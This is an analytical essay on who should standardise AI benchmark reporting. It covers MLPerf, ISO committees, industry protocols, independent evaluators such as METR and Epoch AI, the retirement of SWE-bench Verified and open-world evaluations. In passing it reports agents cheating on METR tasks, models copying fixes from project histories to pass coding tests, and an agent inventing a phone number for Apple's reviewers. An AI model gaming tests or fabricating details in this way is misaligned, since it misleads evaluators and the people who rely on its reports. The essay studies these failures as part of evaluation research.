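Each company entering MLPerf runs the tests on its own machines and submits its code, logs and a description of the system by a common deadline. The entrants then review each other's submissions for several weeks and can object to anything that seems to break the rules. For the benchmarks that measure how fast a system runs a trained model, MLCommons can also audit submissions, including some chosen at random. MLCommons then publishes all the results together, along with the code. It owns the MLPerf name,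 and its rules for using the name in advertising require companies to state which version and division a score comes from and to label any result that hasn't been reviewed.

These rules work largely because rivals check each other. An engineer at one chip company knows the tricks that another might use and has good reason to report them. A similar system for language models could have a closed division, where every model uses the same simple scaffold, and an open division, where developers use their own. SWE-bench's two leaderboards are close to this arrangement.

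Two problems would remain. MLPerf's entrants choose which benchmarks to enter, so they can still report selectively. And hardware reviewers can find most kinds of cheating in the code and logs, but checking a language model for contamination would require its training data, which developers are unlikely to show to competitors. MLCommons responded to the second problem in AILuminate, its late-2024 benchmark of chatbots' responses to hazardous requests, by using a hidden set of prompts for official results.

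### The formal standards committees

International standards take a slower route, through SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, and each has one vote. These bodies nominate the experts who write the drafts. Many of the experts work for companies, which can afford to lend staff for years, so industry does much of the writing even though countries hold the votes. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* mentions that the company takes part in SC 42.

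A text starts as a proposal and becomes a working draft, then a committee draft, then a draft international standard, which the national bodies vote on. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If 30 participating members are the only voters and nine object, the text fails even though 21 support it. The process often takes about three years.

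SC 42 published a specification in 2022 for measuring how well machine-learning systems perform classification tasks, such as detecting spam. Its work on chatbots and agents is less advanced. Manheim writes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that an ISO standard for evaluating language models is still being developed, and directs readers to checklists such as STREAM in the meantime.

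The European committee, JTC 21, also consists of national standards bodies, though larger countries' votes count for more. If the European Commission formally accepts one of its standards, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. The committee's first task was to write standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and it missed the original deadline of April 2025. Developers of general-purpose models are still waiting for the standardised protocols that the Act mentions.

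Committees this slow shouldn't choose benchmarks, because models will have saturated many of the benchmarks before the final vote. The committees are better suited to setting standards for things that change little, such as definitions, how to calculate uncertainty and what a test report should contain. OpenAI helped to found the Appia Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, to turn such general standards into criteria that an assessor can check. OpenAI's list of what an assessment should disclose covers the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available, and the checks on the results. Much of this overlaps with STREAM, so agreement on a reporting standard may be closer than one would expect from the number of organisations.

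### One protocol and a joint report

Developers could agree on one way of running the open benchmarks, test their current and older models that way, and publish the results in a report they all sign. This would not require founding or joining an organization, and it would serve as a stopgap until independent auditors can take over. It would also keep the tests that readers already know, unlike the suggestion that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

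For SWE-bench Verified, the companies might agree to run all 500 tasks five times each, at maximum reasoning effort, in a simple scaffold with only a command line. Results for older models would be especially valuable, because outsiders can no longer test a model once a company withdraws it from sale. The developers still have these models and could run GPT-5 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the new rules. Readers would then have a chart of progress based on the same test throughout.

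The hardest part would be choosing the scaffold, as OpenAI's dispute with ARC Prize showed. The report could give two scores for each model, as ARC Prize now does, one in the common scaffold and one in the developer's own. The companies would also have to decide what signing the report meant. To vouch for a rival's score, a company would need to read the rival's logs, which may contain reasoning the rival keeps private. Without that check, the report would show only that every company had promised to follow the same protocol, though that would still be an improvement on the current tables.

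### Can companies be trusted to write their own tests?

Critics object that companies would be grading themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies have picked. This slightly overstates the problem, since government institutes also test some models. Supporters of industry standards can reply that developers could write the testing protocol and let outsiders run the tests. OpenAI has moved in this direction by backing two California bills on independent assessors and AI auditors.

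Letting outsiders run the tests would not stop the largest companies from writing rules that suit them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". He has some reason to worry, because the planned authority would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need testing, and 李 reports fears that it could become a barrier for developers of open models. But Meta and most open-model developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, so the burden would at first fall mainly on the founders.

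FINRA addresses this problem with a board on which public members outnumber industry members. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that such a board can still drift towards the industry's view. It proposes letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, but not letting their money influence the definitions of "safe" and "tested". This division seems sensible because a faster computer helps every evaluator, while a small change in a definition can favour one company.

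Competition law also limits what rivals can agree on. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private American standards association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that one of the makers, Allied Tube, could be held liable. An agreement to run a benchmark five times would be much safer legally, provided any developer could join and nobody had to use it. But Lehane also wants shared standards on "when development should slow or stop", and an agreement between the three leading developers to delay products looks more like a restriction on supply. SEC supervision helps protect FINRA from such claims, and a body without government oversight would not have that protection.

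### Who would go first?

Every developer benefits from vague comparisons as long as its rivals' scores are equally vague. If one company alone adopted a strict testing protocol, the scores it published at its next launch would probably be lower and look worse beside those of companies that still chose their own settings.

Supporters reply that the first company to submit would gain by it, because it could present itself as honest and draw attention to its rivals' refusals. Economists call a version of this argument unravelling. Suppose three companies know that their models would score 80, 70 and 60 on a common test. Buyers know the three scores but not which company has which, so they expect 70 from each. If the company with 80 submits its model, buyers expect 65 from the other two. The company with 70 then gains by submitting too, and buyers can work out that the last company has 60.

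The argument depends on buyers noticing which developers haven't reported a score under the common protocol. That is hard to notice at present, because every developer publishes its own scores. A company that would score 60 under the protocol could announce an 82 by using a better scaffold and more attempts, and many readers would take it at face value. A company that did use the protocol would gain much more if journalists and large customers treated scores obtained any other way as missing.

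The standard example of a first mover is the crash-test programme Euro NCAP, which began in 1997. Carmakers complained that the tests were so severe that no car could earn the top rating. Five months later a Volvo did, and manufacturers now take part because good ratings sell cars. This example supports the claim about going first, but it is weaker evidence for letting industry set the standard, because carmakers did not design the tests. Euro NCAP could also buy a car and crash it without the manufacturer's help. Evaluators can likewise test an AI model once it is on sale, but they need the developer's cooperation to test it before release. Large customers could use their contracts to put some pressure on developers to cooperate, as Taylor wants federal agencies to do.

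## The case for civil society setting the standard

Buyers trust Euro NCAP's crash ratings partly because carmakers neither write nor run the tests. Some people want AI benchmarks to work the same way, with universities, non-profits and foundations in charge. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told a workshop that at present "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A government could end this practice, but governments use AI too, and an agency that has already deployed a model may be reluctant to find it unreliable.

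### The argument from Tocqueville

*Why Tocqueville Would Embrace AI Benchmarking* (Jensen and Reynolds, 2025) makes this case at length. Jensen and Reynolds work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and their main concern is AI agents that advise people on public decisions. A defence analyst, a city council or a voter usually can't see how a model arrived at its advice, so they depend on tests, and whoever writes the tests decides what the model is judged on. If a city uses a model to process benefit claims and tests only its speed, the results won't show whether it is turning away people who qualify.

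Jensen and Reynolds argue that neither companies nor the state should make this choice alone. Companies may exaggerate what their systems can do in order to sell them, and public bodies may play down failures to avoid political trouble.

Jensen and Reynolds turn for a remedy to Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who published *Democracy in America* in the 1830s. Tocqueville thought that people in a democracy, being equal and free to pursue their own interests, tend to retreat into private life. On their own they "can achieve almost nothing", which makes it easier for a despot to take over. His remedy was the association, a group that people form freely to deal with a shared problem. Jensen and Reynolds see benchmarking as a new kind of association, in which specialists and the people affected by a system would agree on what counts as a good answer, test models against it and publish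 the results, "free of direct government or business sector control".

That last step doesn't quite follow. Even if neither companies nor the state should decide alone, they could decide together, with civil society holding some of the votes. Jensen and Reynolds's scheme looks rather like this. Companies supply computing power and technical advice, public agencies supply data and act on the results, and NIST continues to set standards. They seem to use "independent" to mean that civil society should lead while others still take part.

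Their argument about expertise is stronger. Their team at CSIS built a benchmark that asks models for advice in foreign policy crises. DeepSeek-V2, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct recommended force more readily than other models, especially when advising democracies such as the United States and Britain. These models are now old, but the example still supports the argument. A crisis has no answer key, so the people writing the test need to know the subject, and many of them work at universities and think tanks.

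The same reasoning counts against a single test standard. Jensen and Reynolds quote researchers who say that a truly general benchmark does not exist, and want separate tests for separate fields, written by different groups. Their plan would therefore create more benchmarks. However, they suggest that a law could set standard practices for reporting results, so readers would at least know how each group had run its test.

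### When associations go wrong

The political scientist Robert Putnam found that strong civic networks in Italy went with better government, and concluded that Tocqueville was right. But Jensen and Reynolds also present evidence against their own view. Sheri Berman showed that Weimar Germany had a rich network of associations too, and that the Nazi party used parts of it in its rise. Other researchers have found similar patterns in Spain and Italy in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

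Jensen and Reynolds accept that Putnam generalised too far. Drawing on American pragmatist philosophers such as John Dewey, they instead make the more modest claim that associations can be useful for solving particular problems, provided their members aim at democratic goals. This claim is easier to defend, but it gives much less reason to prefer associations to a well-run public agency.

The nearest equivalent danger in benchmarking is that a company gains influence over a group that readers trust because it looks independent. Jensen and Reynolds mention research showing that large companies can game popular leaderboards. Having many groups offers some protection, since ten are harder for a company to influence than one.

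### Public money and independence

Jensen and Reynolds make three recommendations for the United States:

- Legislators should fund benchmarking by universities, think tanks and local organisations, and help such groups learn enough about AI to take part. Congress should also work out which committees could hold regular hearings on the results.
- Legislators should give AI companies and public agencies reasons to work with civil society on tests, through legal requirements or tax breaks.
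- Foundations should jointly pay for several large benchmarking programmes. Jensen and Reynolds consider this the most important step, because it protects independence.

Public funding and legal incentives would give the state some influence over groups that are supposed to be independent of it. Reynolds nevertheless asked for public money again in CSIS's *Toward Reliable AI, from the Bottom Up*, which urges the Trump administration to fund benchmarking. The same team also wants industry and government partners for a set of military tests, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*.

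Funding need not mean control, and universities regularly criticise the governments that pay for their research. An evaluator's independence depends largely on the terms of its funding. It is fairly free under a ten-year grant that gives the funder no say over the questions or the publication date, but not under a grant that a minister can cancel each year. Tax breaks look riskier, because a company that gets one for working with a civil society group will probably look for an undemanding group. A legislature could avoid this by having someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

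Foundation money carries a similar risk because foundations can change their priorities quickly, so Jensen and Reynolds ask for long-term commitments. Jensen and Reynolds also have a stake in the outcome, because a think tank that writes benchmarks could apply for the money they recommend. CSIS states that their report had no direct sponsor.

### Non-profit evaluators at every launch

Jensen and Reynolds say little about prompts, scaffolds or numbers of trials. A more practical plan, from spring 2026, starts with these details. Non-profit evaluators would all use a standard method to run every benchmark whose score appears in a launch announcement or model card.

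A company would give the evaluator access to a nearly final version of its model at least a week before launch, along with a list of the benchmarks it wanted to report. The evaluator would run each benchmark in the standard set-up. If the company preferred its own scaffold or tools, the evaluator would also run the benchmark with those and report both scores. The evaluator would commit in advance to publishing the results on launch day, whatever they were. Under this plan, readers of OpenAI's launch table would have seen both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, not just the higher one.

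One non-profit could do all this, but several specialists would probably do it better, each covering a field such as programming, cybersecurity or biosecurity. They could also write new tests and run companies' private ones. A developer would give an evaluator its internal benchmark, and the evaluator would test other companies' models on it and publish the scores but not the questions. These scores could fill a gap in tables like OpenAI's for Astra.

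The plan has rules to protect the evaluators' independence. Their money would come from AI companies, governments and outside donors, and every evaluator would have to be able to survive losing any one funder. AI companies would have no seats on the board. The evaluators could change the standard method as models improved, but they would have to record each change and warn readers not to compare scores from before and after it.

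Supporters of this plan, like supporters of a protocol agreed by industry, hope that one company will go first and put pressure on its rivals. They also expect some help from large customers, many of whom test every new model themselves and could save work by requiring independent scores before signing a contract.

The plan would do more to standardize test protocols than to reduce selective reporting, because the company would still choose the benchmarks. Evaluators could greatly reduce selective reporting by making a short list of benchmarks compulsory. It is also hard to check that the public gets the same model the evaluator tested. Re-running a sample of questions after launch would catch a large change but could easily miss a small one.

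A week may also be too short. METR, a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents, needs at least one to two weeks for its best-known test.

### What independent evaluators already do

METR has already tested several companies' models before release, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). Such work mostly concerns safety. Outsiders test ordinary capabilities mainly after launch, and they use quite different methods.

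Epoch AI tries to treat every model alike. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, with the same prompt and no other instructions, each at its developer's default temperature. The error bars on its charts cover one standard error either way, about half the width of a 95% confidence interval, so two models whose bars don't quite touch may still be equally good. For most of the tests it runs, readers can open a log of the model's answers and see how the harness scored them. A CAPTCHA keeps automated programs out of the logs so that the questions don't end up in training data.

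Applying the same scoring rules to every model can produce odd results. Epoch AI's harness gives no credit for answers in the wrong format, and Yi-34B-Chat, an older Chinese model, scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score 25%. That result fairly reflects how the model did under Epoch AI's rules, but it is a poor measure of how much science the model knew.

HELM, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), was an early attempt to standardise the whole benchmarking process. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* describes software that puts many benchmarks into one format and sends them to every model through one interface. HELM originally measured seven things, which systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark* lists as accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias,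 toxicity and efficiency. By contrast, the launch announcements of 2025 included 231 benchmarks but none for bias.

HELM also publishes the prompts it sends to each model and the responses. Stanford CRFM promises this in *HELM Arabic* (2025), a ranking of models in Arabic, and in June 2026 it added a notice about a bug that had affected the first version. Other evaluators can reproduce the results with the same software, so outsiders have a good chance of finding such mistakes themselves.

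METR does not treat every model alike. It measures a "time horizon", which expresses an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people needed one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.
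2. It tries the new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold and fixes faults that have nothing to do with ability.
3. It runs the agent six times on each task in a larger, separate set, about 1,000 runs in all.
4. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR corrects those scores.
5. It fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

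When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon does not mean that GPT-5 could do half of every two-hour task, or that it could work alone for two hours.

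Because METR picks the scaffold after trying the model, its results better reflect what each model can do at its best than results from a test with fixed settings would, but they also depend more on METR's judgement. In a note for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. It describes its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) calls even the expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated".

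Artificial Analysis does similar work, but it is a company, so it counts as part of industry here. Its Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations into one score, giving equal weight to office work, programming, science and general knowledge. The company repeats tests more often when they have fewer questions: it runs 3,000 factual questions once, 66 command-line tasks three times and 40 hard physics problems five times. It also tries not to mark models down for formatting, so Yi-34B-Chat might have done better on its tests.

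Other AI models grade some of the answers. For its test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis uses panels of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce the risk that a grader will score models from its own family too highly. This is a sensible precaution, though all three companies also have models in the ranking.

Artificial Analysis changes the index often. In June 2026, it upgraded three of the tests, removed one and gave more weight to agents' work. In August, it changed the models that grade the answers and reported that scores rose slightly as a result. Frequent revision keeps the index useful for choosing a model today, but makes it a poor record of progress unless the company re-runs old models each time.

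### Access by permission

None of these organisations can make a developer hand over a model. Epoch AI has no results from its own tests for models that companies use only internally, and METR can test a model before launch only if the developer agrees.

This dependence can affect what an evaluator publishes. In early 2026 METR assessed the risks at several AI companies, with their cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good relations influenced the assessment's design. METR gave companies a "silent exit option" and set itself a fairly high bar for challenging their requests to remove material. It deserves credit for disclosing this, and it might have had no access without such concessions. But readers can't know how much the concessions changed the report.

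Like civil society groups, Britain's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary access, but Parliament could give the institute legal powers. A civil society standard for testing models before release would therefore probably need government backing, at least to secure access, though a standard for testing models already on sale would not.

### Who pays, and who asked them?

HELM shows what can happen to a standard that nobody has a duty to maintain. Its creators meant to keep it up to date as a "living" benchmark. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* announced that from 1 June 2026 volunteers would maintain the software as best they could, and that the official leaderboards would get no new evaluations. Readers therefore can't use those leaderboards to compare the models of late 2026. The policy mentions a lack of capacity but doesn't explain further.

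Epoch AI is in much better financial shape, but it relies heavily on one donor. The gifts listed with amounts in Epoch AI's *Funders* total about $50 million since 2022, and roughly 96% of that came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation. That figure excludes small donations and paid work, including work for AI companies. Even so, Epoch AI would apparently fail the rule that no single funder should be indispensable.

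Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from AI companies. METR accepts donations, support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small EU contract, but has taken no funding from AI companies apart from free use of their models. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead that evaluators should receive fair payment for their work. A common fund might suit both organizations, since no company would pay its own evaluator, but under the plan the developers' own Frontier Model Forum would start the fund.

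A separate complaint is that nobody elected these evaluators. METR gives priority to testing whether people could lose control of AI systems, a major concern of its staff and donors. A civil rights group might put discrimination first, and voters cannot decide which priority should come first. METR has not claimed a public role, and in an early statement it denied that it was offering "meaningful oversight or accountability".

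Jensen and Reynolds would answer that the people affected should help to write the tests, so that benefit claimants, for example, have a say in how a city evaluates the model that handles their claims. This is attractive for local services but hard to picture for a benchmark of hacking or graduate-level physics. A better answer may be that evaluators don't need a mandate to choose a harness or calculate an error bar, because anyone can check their work and ignore it if they dislike it. Governments seem comfortable with this arrangement, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trust in advanced AI. But publishing its method doesn't give an evaluator the authority to decide how much risk the public should accept.

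### Several rankings instead of one

Independence does not by itself make results comparable. A developer can already choose between Epoch AI's scores, METR's time horizons and Artificial Analysis's index, and quote whichever is most flattering. Arena ranks models by users' votes, and its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains that developers can test several versions of an unreleased model there under anonymous labels and receive the results privately. A company could use this to find the version voters like best before launch.

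Some of the disagreement between rankings is useful because they measure different things. A model may be good at long programming tasks and poor at factual questions, and a single ranking would hide that. But when two evaluators run the same benchmark and get different scores, readers need to know why.

Civil society groups have begun to work on this. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluators, planned to release a standard for independent evaluations at its public launch, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. METR's *Careers* page lists contributions to AEF-1, which appears to be the same standard, and to STREAM. According to EvalEval's *Introducing Evaluation Cards*, a research coalition hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI is building a common format for evaluation results and cards that help people interpret them. If evaluators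 adopted the format, a reader could compare two GPQA Diamond scores and see whether the prompts or temperatures differed.

Evaluators are also starting to share software. METR built its own testing system in 2023 but has since moved to Inspect, which Epoch AI also uses. Inspect comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, so two of the best-known independent evaluators now rely on a government's code. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports new estimates, made with Inspect and a larger set of tasks, for 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before. Most of the new estimates fell within the old ones' margins of error. The other 19 models included some that were no longer on sale and some very old ones that would have needed a different scaffold.

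## The case against a single standard or a single standard-setter

Some researchers doubt that a single standard would help, though most of those who disagree about whether government, industry or civil society should set one assume that it would. These researchers expect developers to train towards any test that everyone has to report, so that the test saturates while the abilities it leaves out get less attention. Other critics would standardise only what evaluators disclose, or split the work so that no single body controls it.

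*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI benchmarking with established sciences, where researchers refine their instruments over time. AI researchers write fixed benchmarks quickly and expect them to lose much of their value within months. The best-known programming test lasted only slightly longer.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

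The original SWE-bench, from 2023, used real bugs that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that the rest of the software still works. In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of these problems, assigning three engineers to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

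Nobody required developers to use SWE-bench Verified, but its scores became standard in launch announcements. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures reflected limits of the models or flaws in the test.

OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests reject any repair without a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the task description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that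 weren't in the description. If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks honestly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best model at the time.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task for 15 turns to look for contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original repairs. Gemini reproduced one, with the correct line numbers, when given only the task's identifier. These examples prove that questions and answers had leaked into the training data, but they do not measure how much the leak raised scores.

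On 23 February 2026, 18 months after launching the benchmark, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mentions a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated test can inflate the scores of a company's rivals, especially developers of open models. OpenAI may have had that motive, but its evidence also counted against its own model, and it published examples that outsiders could check.

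### The replacement fails too

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that Scale AI had released with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The recommendation lasted four and a half months.

In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor reports auditing the whole set and finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The contributor told the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. Meanwhile, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

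In July, OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and reading nearby code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

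A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 of the 731 tasks. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so such a model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have guessed what a hidden test checked for or memorized the original repair. Some tests were also weak enough for an incomplete repair to pass.

Opponents of a standard suite can fairly use SWE-bench Verified as their main example. A regulator that had written it into a rule in 2025 would have been enforcing a discredited test by the following spring, and one that had then followed OpenAI's advice would have had the same problem again by the summer. The test also rewarded a narrow skill. Its 500 tasks were all repairs to Python software, so a developer whose model was unusually good at phone apps or at reviewing other people's code would have got no credit for it.

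But the flawed tasks came from turning old project records into test questions, not from standardisation. Any benchmark built that way could have them, however few people used it. The benchmark's popularity gave OpenAI and others a reason to spend months looking for faults that might have remained for years in an obscure one.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) would keep leaderboards but asks for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would contain the results of any audit, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset where one exists. The second score could separate models that tie on the full benchmark. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a score of 80%, but one passes none of the 82 flawed tasks and the other passes 31. On the remaining 418 tasks, the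 first scores 95.7% and the second 88.3%.

### Giving up standardisation to test real work

Better questions would not satisfy everyone. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to train on. Some platforms for running agent benchmarks are already used for training too. A model can therefore improve at a type of task without getting better at the work the task is meant to represent. It may even get worse at that work. For example, a model may learn to always guess on multiple-choice medical questions, which would be dangerous in a clinic.

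Benchmarks can also make a model look weaker than it is. An agent may fail a task because it hits a CAPTCHA or a usage limit, and nobody can step in to help when hundreds of tasks run automatically.

In May 2026 Kapoor and colleagues proposed adding open-world evaluations. An evaluator gives an agent one long, realistic task, often on the live internet, lets people help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and studies the record of what the agent did. In their first experiment, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which meant signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and waiting for the review. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went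 on developing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

A programming benchmark would probably have missed both the invented phone number and the warning that app stores may soon receive automated submissions in bulk. The researchers told Apple four weeks before they published.

They acknowledge that the method cannot rank models, because two groups running nominally the same evaluation can get results that aren't comparable, and differences between runs may be larger than differences between agents. An agent with a 5% chance of success could still succeed on a single attempt, so one success shows that a task is possible but is little evidence of reliability. Repeating the test a year later doesn't help much either, because the agent may find an account of the first attempt online.

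Judging the results takes experts and a lot of time, since the record of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens. The cost of runs also varies widely. Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have agents build a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into code a computer can run. Even at $1,000 a run, testing one model once on 500 tasks would cost $500,000.

Kapoor and colleagues want this work to complement benchmarks, not replace them. They still ask evaluators to share some habits, which are to state what they mean to measure, do a dry run, watch the agent as it works, record every human intervention, release the logs and report the cost. Most of that is a reporting standard, which suggests that even people who give up on common tests see a use for common disclosure. A government that wants early warning of a new capability could learn more from one well-documented run than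 from a leaderboard, though a customer choosing between two models would learn very little from that run.

### Authority that evaluations have not earned

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, object to the word "standard". They start from NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by subject experts and usually approved by a recognised organisation. People trust standards partly because of the slow process behind them, in which manufacturers, users, regulators and others argue until most can accept the result.

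In most industries the standard comes first, and an evaluation checks whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI, companies and others release evaluations without an agreed standard and then talk about the evaluations as if they were standards. They call this the standards metaphor. It lets a company that has written a test of "safety" or "fairness" appear to be an expert on the subject, when its staff may know a lot about AI but little about child protection or discrimination. It also hides the choices inside the test, such as whose harms to count and which languages to include.

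SWE-bench Verified was a "standard" only in the sense that many people used it. No recognised body had approved it, and it lost its standing when the company that had helped create it said it no longer worked.

Abdu and Jacobs also think the comparison can help companies delay regulation. They quote testimony to the US Senate in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI with aeroplanes and cars but said the science of testing AI was in its infancy and needed funding. They think this puts technical research, and so the industry's own experts, at the centre of the policy. But what later happened to two leading programming tests supports Amodei's view that the science was immature, and a government could fund measurement while regulating.

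Abdu and Jacobs argue that making evaluations more like real standards would not help by itself, because a more official-looking test would have even more unearned authority. They want governments to agree on the goals, with the people affected taking part, before choosing evaluations. They also point out that since about the 1980s small groups of firms have produced standards faster by skipping wider deliberation. Critics could say that the body Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would do the same.

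The case against a single standard or standard-setter is strongest for tests that involve a judgement about society, such as what counts as fair treatment, and much weaker for technical choices such as the number of trials. Formal committees are also slow, and often take twice as long to produce a standard as SWE-bench Verified lasted.

### A common record for every result

Developers and evaluators could keep their own tests and agree only on how to describe the results. The EvalEval coalition's common format is the most developed attempt at this. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the schema (a fixed list of fields with rules for filling them in) and a public repository of results that follow it. By May 2026 the repository covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 different formats.

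Each record describes one evaluation run. It lists who ran the test, whether they developed the model, which model they tested, which company or software hosted it, and settings such as the temperature and maximum answer length. The results come with an explanation of the metric, including whether a higher score is better, because 0.31 might be good on a test of toxic language and poor on a test of programming. A separate file can hold every question, answer and individual score, and for an agent, every tool call.

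Converters translate the output of three common harnesses, so evaluators don't have to fill in forms. The schema also accepts incomplete records, which lets it include old results and results copied from papers.

A reader can compare two such records to see why their scores might differ. For example, the repository keeps LLaMA 65B's conflicting MMLU scores as valid results from different harnesses. In 2023, it took an investigation to find that the different harnesses had caused the conflict.

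The files of individual answers can also show why two scores differ. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM and compared the answers with the official ones. On one benchmark, the official record for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, all marked wrong, while the new run produced real answers and a low but non-zero score. On another, the two runs had used different questions despite following the same procedure. A reader with only the final percentages could have mistaken either problem for a real difference in performance.

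The main weakness is that a common form doesn't oblige anyone to complete it, and most records have large gaps. With the 31 formats weighted equally, only 23% of records on average include the temperature, and 27% include the company or system that hosted the model. The host is missing or unknown in 98% of all individual results.

### Evaluation Cards

A long file of settings is also hard to read. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a layer on top of the repository that adds information about the benchmarks and models and displays four signals:

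- Reproducibility shows whether the record has the minimum settings that someone would need to repeat the run.
- Completeness gives the share of 28 fields about a benchmark and its results that contain information.
- Provenance tells readers whether the score came from the developer or a third party, and lists known risks of the benchmark.
- Comparability flags results for the same model that differ by more than 5%, along with any differences in the settings.

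The cards show researchers the technical fields and give policymakers plain sentences, such as one saying that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. They also trace each score to the exact part of the benchmark it came from. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% "on MATH" refers to one section of a 500-question version, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

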